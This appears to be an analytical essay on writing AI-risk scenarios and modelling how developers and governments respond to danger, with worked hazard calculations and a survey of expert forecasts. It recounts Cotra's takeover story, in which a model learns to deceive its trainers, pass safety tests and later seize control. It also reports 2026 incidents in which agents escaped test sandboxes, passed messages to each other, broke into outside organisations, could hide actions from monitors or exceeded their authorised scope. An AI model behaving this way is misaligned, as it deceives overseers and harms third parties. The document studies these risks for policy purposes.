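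There are other reasons for doubt. Citizens could own shares in the AI companies, or use their own AI advisers to notice what was happening and organise against it, and voters might insist on keeping people in certain jobs while their votes still counted. The argument also relies on a chain of plausible mechanisms that have hardly been measured, so nobody knows how strong each one is. These are good reasons to give the outcome a modest probability, but a scenario that holds institutions fixed rules it out entirely.

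To avoid this, the writer can track the conditions an institution depends on instead of assuming that the institution continues. For democracy, these could be the share of public revenue that comes from people's work, the share of soldiers and officials who are human and could refuse an order, and how often elected politicians overrule the advice of their AI systems. All three can change gradually while the parliament, the courts and the constitution stay the same.

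## Deciding whether developers and governments respond to danger

In gradual disempowerment, companies and governments change because they benefit from it, and hardly anyone is thinking about a catastrophe. But people also change course because they are frightened. A government may pass a law after an accident, or a company may shelve a product that failed its safety tests. A scenario writer has to decide whether people respond to danger, and the decision often determines how the scenario ends.

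The simplest choice is a no-new-measures baseline, which assumes that nobody does more than they do already. A writer can then work out how serious a danger is before arguing about who would deal with it.

### Cotra's baseline

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), argued that AI systems will more likely than not take over from humanity, possibly by force, if three assumptions hold:

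- *Racing forward.* AI companies try to train the most powerful systems they can, and don't pause before those systems could defeat all of humanity.
- *Human feedback scales far.* Companies can get an AI that does scientific research by itself just by training larger models on harder tasks and rewarding the behaviour that people like.
- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday use, but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

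Cotra's story follows Magma, the fictional company in Karnofsky's nearcast. Magma trains a model called Alex to do everything a human scientist can do at a computer. Magma's staff reward good work and penalise lies, but they make mistakes, and Alex learns enough about its training to predict those mistakes. Whenever a false answer would score higher than an honest one, training pushes Alex towards the false answer. Alex still passes every safety test that Magma can devise, because Magma also rewards it for looking safe.

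Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. Technology advances so fast that the staff can no longer follow the details, and they judge the copies by crude measures such as profits. Cotra argued that Alex can then earn the most reward by seizing control of whatever determines its rewards. If Alex has a goal other than reward, it still has a reason to escape human control.

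The assumptions about Magma's behaviour matter most if Alex tries to seize control too early and the staff catch it. A cautious company might stop using the system. In Cotra's scenario, Magma penalises the behaviour and keeps using Alex, and she expected the penalty to teach Alex to wait until it could succeed. The same incident could therefore end the danger or hide it, depending on how the company responds.

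Cotra wrote that she assumed racing and naive safety as a starting point, "not because I believe they are true." In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of a takeover tended to turn to how people would respond to warning signs. She wanted to work out first what would happen if people did very little, and she left countermeasures to later posts by Karnofsky. She was not certain of her answer even to this narrower question. She had also simplified the story by making AI arrive sooner, and change the world more abruptly, than she expected.

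Cotra's conclusion is a conditional forecast, so anyone who wants an unconditional one has to estimate how likely her three assumptions are. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 60% if all three hold and 10% otherwise. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that all three hold will put the overall risk at 25% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%), while someone who puts that chance at 80% will get 50%, even if the two agree about everything in Cotra's argument.

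Cotra did think that the racing assumption might turn out to be accurate. If enormously powerful AI is possible, she expected someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race for it, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. The least cautious developers would then lead, which would make the naive safety assumption roughly accurate too. (A company that pauses for a few weeks, as some did in 2026, may still be racing.)

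She also doubted that the evidence would ever be clear enough to stop them. If Magma's researchers no longer find bad behaviour, their training may have worked, or Alex may have learned to anticipate their tests. Optimists and pessimists could cite the same results for years. Meanwhile the systems might be curing diseases and making a lot of money, so there would be strong pressure to believe the optimists.

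### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people who predict disasters often underestimate how much others will do to avoid them. He called this *sleepwalk bias* because the forecasts show people walking into a disaster as if asleep.

Schubert's examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and of resources running out, and the year 2000 problem. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900, but programmers repaired many of them in time. Schubert thought that most, and perhaps all, of these dangers could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

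He gave two causes for the bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and people confuse warnings with predictions. A *warning* states what will happen unless somebody acts, and a *prediction* states what the forecaster would bet on. An engineer might warn that a bridge will collapse within five years unless the city repairs it, yet bet heavily that it will still be standing, because the city nearly always pays for repairs. Anyone who mistakes the warning for a prediction will think the engineer was wrong when the bridge survives.

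Schubert suggested that people may have a reason to predict disaster outright instead of warning what will happen if nobody acts. People expect somebody to act, so they can easily ignore such a warning. An outright prediction is more alarming and may prompt the action that makes it false.

He concluded that if people who study existential risk share the bias, that is a reason to be somewhat less worried, but that they have thought about these questions a lot and may have corrected for it or even overcorrected. He also warned against using the argument to justify doing less, because optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too, by making people complacent.

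A reader replied with examples of disasters that people had failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to avert the First World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 while it was still fighting Britain, although many of its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but many of its lifeboats left with empty seats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders took risks because they assumed the authorities had learned to prevent recessions.

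Schubert answered that he had never claimed that people always act, only that forecasters on average underestimate how often they do. A disaster that nobody prevented counts against his claim only if forecasters had expected someone to prevent it. The 2008 crisis, as the reader described it, was a disaster that forecasters had expected someone to prevent.

### Whether the past is a good guide

Schubert's examples don't show how common the bias is, because he chose predicted disasters, most of which didn't happen. (Marx is an awkward case, since Russia did have a bloody revolution in 1917.) Selecting failed predictions of doom makes forecasters look too gloomy, just as selecting wars and shipwrecks would make people look too complacent. Another reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which is hard to assemble.

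Even a representative sample would be difficult to interpret. Suppose forecasters gave each of 100 disasters a 50% chance, and 20 happened. The forecasters expected 50, so they were 30 too high. Suppose also that people's efforts averted another 20, so 40 would have happened if nobody had acted. If the forecasters completely ignored those efforts, 20 of the 30 excess predicted disasters came from sleepwalk bias and 10 from overrating the dangers themselves. To divide the error this way, a researcher would have to know how many disasters there would have been without those efforts.

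It is hard to establish that repairs prevented serious failures even for the year 2000 problem. Some countries that spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures. Perhaps the danger was smaller than people thought, or perhaps those countries benefited from software that American companies had already fixed. For human extinction, the sample is biased in another way, because nobody would be around to record a failure to prevent it.

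Schubert later added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The year 2000 problem met hardly any of them, but the takeover in Cotra's story meets nearly all. Readers may dispute the judgements in the table.

| What makes sleepwalking more likely | Year 2000 problem | Takeover in Cotra's story |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster arrives too fast | No, programmers had years | Yes, once the copies are doing research |
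| People can't easily observe the danger | No, engineers could test for it | Yes, Alex passes the tests |
| More immediate concerns crowd it out | No, the date was fixed and the press covered it heavily | Probably, because AI is bringing large benefits |
| Conflict or free-riding gets in the way | Not much, because each company had its own systems to protect | Yes, a company that stops may lose to a rival |
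| The problem is technically harder than people first thought | No, the work was mostly tedious | Yes, because penalising bad behaviour teaches Alex to hide it |

The success of the year 2000 repairs is therefore weak evidence about whether people would stop Alex. It may be more relevant to a slower and more visible harm, such as AI-assisted fraud, which costs banks money and so gives them their own reason to act. Schubert suspected that people don't distinguish enough between situations like these. If so, they would overestimate sleepwalking in most cases but underestimate it in some, possibly including a hidden AI takeover.

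The danger in Cotra's story is fast and hidden only towards the end, though. She published it in 2022, and governments could require safety tests or restrict deployment long before anyone builds a model like Alex. People have much more time to respond in those earlier years, but the danger is easier to dismiss because nothing terrible has happened yet. A scenario in which nobody acts until the last few months should explain why the earlier warnings failed.

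*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. But it argues that this shows only that institutions can improve, not that safeguards will be good enough or arrive in time. A regulator can improve every year and still fall further behind the technology. Even one that keeps pace will not provide enough protection if its safeguards were too weak to begin with. Aviation regulators also learned a lot by investigating crashes, which would be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone.

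### Forecasts that change the outcome

If people respond to forecasts, publishing a probability may change it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post on the blog Unfolding Atlas, gives the example of climate scientists whose alarming forecasts persuade governments to cut emissions, making the worst outcomes less likely. Most forecasts, such as astronomers' predictions of when the sun will swallow the Earth, don't affect the outcome, but forecasts of disasters reach people who can do something about them.

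Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 40% if nobody is worried, and every 10 percentage points in the published forecast prompts enough safety work to cut the risk by 6 points. If the published probability is *p*, the true probability is then

40% − 0.6 × *p*

| Published probability | Probability after people respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 4% |

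A forecaster who ignores the response will publish 40%, and the risk will fall to 16%. If the forecaster then publishes 16%, people will relax and the risk will rise to about 30%. The only forecast that stays true once published is 25%, the solution of *p* = 40% − 0.6 × *p*. The forecaster could approach it by repeatedly publishing the latest risk, because the error shrinks each time as the forecasts go from 40% to 16%, 30%, 22%, 27%, 24% and so on.

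This wouldn't work if people reacted more strongly. Suppose the risk starts at 75% and falls by 20 points for every 10 points in the forecast, until it reaches zero. The stable forecast is again 25%. But if the forecaster first publishes 30%, the risk becomes 15%. Publishing 15% raises the risk to 45%, and publishing 45% cuts it to zero. The forecaster would have to calculate the stable forecast from how people respond, which nobody knows for AI.

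A reader of the Unfolding Atlas post explained why a stable forecast usually exists. On a graph with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, stable forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve showing how the risk responds to the forecast can't be below the diagonal at 0% or above it at 100%. If the curve is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the risk, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

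Jumps can happen, however. Suppose a law halts the largest AI training runs whenever an official panel puts the risk at 20% or more, and that the risk is 30% if the runs continue and 5% if they stop. The panel then can't publish a correct number, because the true risk is 30% if it publishes anything below 20%, and 5% if it publishes 20% or more.

An accurate forecast may also do less good than an exaggerated one. In the example with the table, an honest forecaster publishes 25% and the risk stays at 25%, while one who exaggerates and publishes 60% lowers it to 4%. Anyone who wants to prevent a disaster will therefore be tempted to exaggerate, but people who notice may stop listening, and the next forecast will then have much less effect.

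The post recommends conditional forecasts instead. The forecaster in the example could publish a 40% risk with no extra safety work and a 16% risk with a specified programme of work. Both numbers would remain correct whatever people decided to do, and the difference between them would show how much the programme reduces the risk. The post also suggests that people disagree about AI risk partly because they assume different responses without saying so. Two people who agree about the technology may give very different probabilities if one expects strict regulation and the other expects none.

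A conditional forecast gives the chance of a catastrophe if the programme goes ahead. A reader who wants the overall chance still has to estimate how likely people are to go ahead with it.

### What 272 experts expected with and without precautions

The largest attempt to get such a pair of forecasts for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

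Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

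The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. The last column is approximate because the paper rounds some of these figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
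| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the system itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

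So the panel expected modest precautions to remove roughly half the risk in these areas, which makes the choice of baseline very important. Someone who quotes 21.5% as the experts' prediction is assuming that nobody takes any new precautions before late 2030. The experts estimated the risk under each scenario, so a reader who wants a single prediction has to decide how likely each scenario is. If the scenarios are equally likely and there are no others, the risk from dangerous capabilities is about 17%.

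The experts thought that precautions would reduce the risk from racing by the largest proportion and the risk from concentration of power by the smallest. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues caution that a large fall may mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that people are already working on it, or that it started higher and had further to fall. Using proportions partly corrects for different starting levels but can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

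All of these probabilities depend on a lenient definition of catastrophe. It includes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as outcomes such as authoritarian lock-in and a total surveillance state, so two experts could give the same probability while imagining different disasters. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

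The choice of experts may also have raised the numbers. Some had volunteered for the survey, and people who are worried about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. The experts also specialized in AI risk and had no tested record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Small differences between rows of the table mean little because different people rated different risks, with 120 claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics.

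The study also did not include a question about the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. That chance must be at least 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk. It would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, but they are not independent. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies could make both more likely. The true figure could be almost anywhere between 21.5% and 85%, so it would be a mistake to add up the 24 probabilities or multiply them together.

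The wording of the scenarios is the main obstacle to using the numbers to choose a policy. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions short because they worried that a more specific version, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

Even "business as usual" is ambiguous. Suppose a company already tests each new model before release and adds a filter whenever it finds a problem. A filter added in 2028 could count as an existing practice or as an additional mitigation. Under "pragmatic mitigations", one expert may have pictured voluntary safety tests and another a licensing law with inspectors. The fall from 21.5% to 12% averages over these interpretations, so a government can't use it to estimate the effect of either voluntary tests or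 licensing.

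## Specifying when and how strongly they respond

The experts in the Delphi study rated "pragmatic mitigations" without being told who would act, or when. A *response rule* fills in those details. It has four parts:

- The *trigger* is the event or finding that makes people act.
- The *delay* is the time between the trigger and the date when the measure starts to work.
- The *reduction* is the share of the hazard rate that the measure removes.
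- The *duration* is how long this lasts before someone repeals the measure, finds a way round it, or builds systems it can't handle.

For example, a writer might assume that if an AI breaks into a hospital network, the leading developers stop their largest training runs within a month, and that this cuts the hazard rate by 30% for half a year. Any of these numbers could be wrong, but a critic can say which one and by how much, which isn't possible if the scenario only assumes that "developers act responsibly."

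The trigger needs careful wording because people will argue afterwards about whether it has happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center recently wrote a *pre-mortem* of a terrorist attack that uses AI, in which they imagined that the attack had happened and worked out why. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, their co-author Stephen Casper defines such an event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's financial threshold for a major harm event is 100 times higher, so a $10 billion cyberattack that killed nobody would trigger a response under Casper's definition but not under the Institute's.

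### A worked example

The cumulative risk over several years is

1 − exp(−*H*)

where *H* is the sum of the yearly hazards, and exp(−*H*) means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*H*. This treats each hazard as a rate that applies continuously through the year. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival, as in the earlier example with a constant hazard, gives nearly the same answer when the hazards are small.

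Suppose the yearly hazard rises from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and then 16% as AI systems become more powerful and people give them more to do. The hazards add up to 31%, so the five-year risk with no response is 1 − exp(−0.31), or about 27%.

Suppose a warning event happens at the start of year two, and governments respond with inspections that cut the hazard by 80%. The cut applies from year three if the inspections take one year to set up, or from year four if they take two. The table adds a slower response, a weaker one, and one that lapses after two years because the inspectors lose their funding.

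| Response | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Sum | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 27% |
| 80% cut from year three | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8% |
| 80% cut from year four | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 11% |
| 80% cut from year five | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 18.2 | 17% |
| 40% cut from year three | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 19.8 | 18% |
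| 80% cut in years three and four only | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 16 | 21.4 | 19% |

Delaying the measure by another year adds only about three percentage points, while letting it lapse adds eleven. An 80% cut that arrives two years late does slightly better than a prompt 40% cut. This is because more than half of the total hazard falls in year five, so having a strong measure in force then matters most. If the hazard fell over time, an early response would matter much more.

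If no warning event occurs, nobody sets up the inspections and the risk is 27%, however good the plans were. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a warning event in time for the cut to start in year three, and otherwise no response. The risk is then about 14% (0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 27%). This estimate may be too low, because an AI that is good at hiding its aims would probably give fewer warnings and also be more dangerous. The 30% of cases without a warning could therefore have higher hazards than the rest.

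Large warning events may well be too rare to rely on. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that meets its threshold for major harm by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 16% chance of one by 2031. A rule triggered only by an event this large will therefore usually do nothing in a scenario that ends that year.

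### The record of 2026

Companies and governments did respond to dangers in 2026, mostly to incidents far below that threshold. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been training and testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in most cases, from one another.

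According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled an outage of that server in early July didn't know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant. Staff removed the exposed passwords and had rebuilt the server by 8 July, but the agents were back on the internet that same day, with a new message board.

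From 10 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the hacking test that OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin halting the tests, and the next day it linked the attack to its own agents.

The length of the delay therefore depends on which event counts as the trigger. OpenAI began to act within a day of the alert, but the alert came nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

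OpenAI then slowed some of its research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The attack was only part of the reason, because OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. That conclusion led it to monitor every use of Astra with tools.

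The same post contains a nearly complete response rule. If monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, which could tempt a company to cut back once the public has lost interest.

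In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training.

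In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, gives the model as an example of what the company will hold back when it needs more time to meet its standards.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. On 31 August it announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped external hacking evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, built a tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and moved about 150 product engineers to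 security work, starting in April.

| Danger | Start | Discovery | Response | Length of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | First message 12 May, attack 10–13 July | First signs seen in late May, alert on 19 July | Tests stopped from 19 July, then a training pause (announced 18 August) | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet | September | By about 20 September | Training pause | 11 days |
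| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope | In internal tests | By late September | October release shelved | No end date given |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | Disclosed 30 July | Higher-risk training environments paused (announced 31 August) | Several weeks |

Five months before these disclosures, Anthropic had weakened its own rule for responding. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A scenario written in 2025 that relied on the pledge would have kept it in force for too long.

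The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord commits the companies to internal controls on their models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry, although the Federal Trade Commission has separately opened an investigation into several AI companies.

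The signing came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but a signature doesn't reduce any risk. At a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a first board review by the same date. Even if they meet these deadlines, more than six months will have passed since the disclosure by then. A scenario's response rule should therefore use a delay of more than six months for the accord, rather than 70 days.

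### Since October

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had restarted training and would now train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. The agents use stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, and that OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be. So nobody outside the company can check whether the condition for lifting the restriction has been met.

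A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

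In November Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On the 30th its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

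This seems inconsistent with the February policy, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause except when it had a significant lead. It then paused even though, by its own account, nobody in the race leads by much. A scenario writer who treated companies' written policies as predictions of their behaviour would have been too optimistic before February and perhaps too pessimistic afterwards.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, as part of an outline for legislation that also includes compulsory risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference between the two waits to competition and investors.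 Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety techniques improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause hurt its competitive position. If so, each further pause may be harder to justify to shareholders, unless rivals pause too.

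The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay amounts to much, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins. The post adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so this disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, and the post accepts that something was moved. But the disclosure doesn't help outsiders judge how much safer the delay has made anything.

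### Why delay is easier to measure than strength

In 2026, companies stopped work within about a day once the right people understood what was happening, but reaching that point could take weeks. A government needed over two months to get signatures on a one-page voluntary document. Anyone writing a scenario set in the next few years can start from delays like these and argue for longer or shorter ones.

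They should allow for delays that are probably longer than in these cases, though, because the public knows only about incidents that the companies or their victims found and disclosed. The companies could also all stop without losing more than a few weeks, whereas an incident that called for a two-year halt might produce a much slower decision, or none.

The record contains far less evidence of how much the responses reduced the hazard. OpenAI gives one measurement. Its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The effect is large, but it concerns one kind of behaviour in one test, and nobody knows how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from such behaviour. The September incident happened after two months of security work, which shows that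 the first round of repairs was incomplete, and perhaps also that OpenAI had become better at catching escapes early.

Pauses are particularly hard to score. A pause by itself only delays more dangerous AI systems, whereas the inspections in the worked example made each year's systems less dangerous. If the hazard doubles every year and the whole industry stops for six weeks, then continues at its old pace, the hazard on any later date is about 8% lower than without the pause. An 11-day stop lowers it by about 2%. If only one company stops, the effect is smaller because its rivals carry on. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

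None of these comes near an 80% cut. A pause could still achieve a large reduction if people use the time well, for example by repairing security weaknesses, as Anthropic reports doing for more than 18,000 of them. The writer then has to estimate the value of the repairs, which could last years beyond the pause or protect only against attacks that are already outdated.

Access for outsiders would help. METR concluded in its report of 5 November that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Mother Jones found that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and that evaluators' access still depends on company policy. OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small speed-up in its own progress. The difference matters for the response rule because a two-month delay loses twice as much ground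 if AI is improving twice as fast.

How long these measures will last is almost unknown, because most are only weeks or months old. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland's AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he writes little about international coordination in his essay. The pauses of 2026 can't settle this disagreement about years of slowdown, because the longest one with a stated length is measured in weeks.

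Casper gives another reason to expect measures to wear out. He estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, and says they are much harder to safeguard reliably. Even if a developer monitors every use of its own model, anyone may be able to download a similar one six months later. If most of the hazard comes from misuse, a scenario could let an 80% cut in hazard shrink after six months instead of lasting until the end.

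### When a government will block a release

Most responses so far have been voluntary. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

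Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which suggested dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also noted that new powers under the EU's AI Act would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

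Two days after the survey closed, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as the kind of restriction the survey asked about, because Anthropic had already released both models. But it shows that a government can act against a particular model, and that a forecast about one kind of restriction can miss another kind that a scenario should include.

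We can apply these dates to the worked example by assuming that year one is 2027 and that a restriction always brings an 80% cut. The 25% chance by 2028 becomes a cut from year three, the next 25% becomes a cut from year five, and the remaining half becomes no cut within the five years. The risk is then about 20% (0.25 × 8% + 0.25 × 17% + 0.5 × 27%), compared with 27% if no government ever acts.

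Even assuming that 20% of the hazard remains is generous to governments, because blocking one release would be unlikely to remove the other 80%. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so banning its release would not have prevented that damage.

The forecasts also predate most of the evidence. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents. The incidents since then give reason to expect earlier restrictions. But the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the other side's argument, since a government doesn't have to block a model that its developer has already held back. *Some* effective response by 2030 could therefore be more likely than a government restriction.

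### Role-play exercises

Another way to find plausible response rules is to have people act as the decision-makers and see what they do. Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the future of AI, developed by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and colleagues. Teams play governments and leading AI companies. In each turn they decide what to research, how much to spend on safety and which policies to pursue, and they negotiate with each other, sometimes in secret. Facilitators work out the results, partly with dice, and describe the new state of the world before the next turn.

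An exercise like this produces responses that a single author might not think of. If the facilitators announce that an AI has sabotaged a power grid, the American team may want to halt training, the company team may offer an audit instead, and the Chinese team may suspect that the incident is a trick to slow it down. The writer can record what prompted each decision, what the players agreed to, and which promises they later broke.

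*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a team that can steal a rival's work has less need to do its own, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These recurring patterns were observed by facilitators without a controlled experiment, so they can suggest that agreements are fragile but can't give the probability that a real one would collapse.

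Players also learn about the trigger more easily than real decision-makers do. A facilitator reads out the warning event to people who have come to play a game about dangerous AI, whereas at OpenAI one team saw the warning signs in May, but in July the managers who needed to know about them did not. Players can also agree in twenty minutes on a treaty that would take diplomats years, so a game is a poor guide to the delay before a real response.

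The rules of the game often determine how strong a measure is. If the facilitators have decided that spending on safety improves the odds of a good outcome, the players will find that it does. The game also distorts how long measures last, because everyone knows it will be over by the evening. A player with one turn left has little to lose by breaking an agreement, but a president may have to deal with the same foreign leader for years.

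Players also face lower stakes than the people they represent. Someone playing a chief executive won't lose a job or face angry shareholders for stopping a profitable project, which probably makes it easier to be cautious. It may also be easier to be reckless, because nobody dies if the gamble fails. Real officials and executives know how their organisations work, but they don't face the consequences in the exercise either, and they may prefer to play the leader they would like to be.

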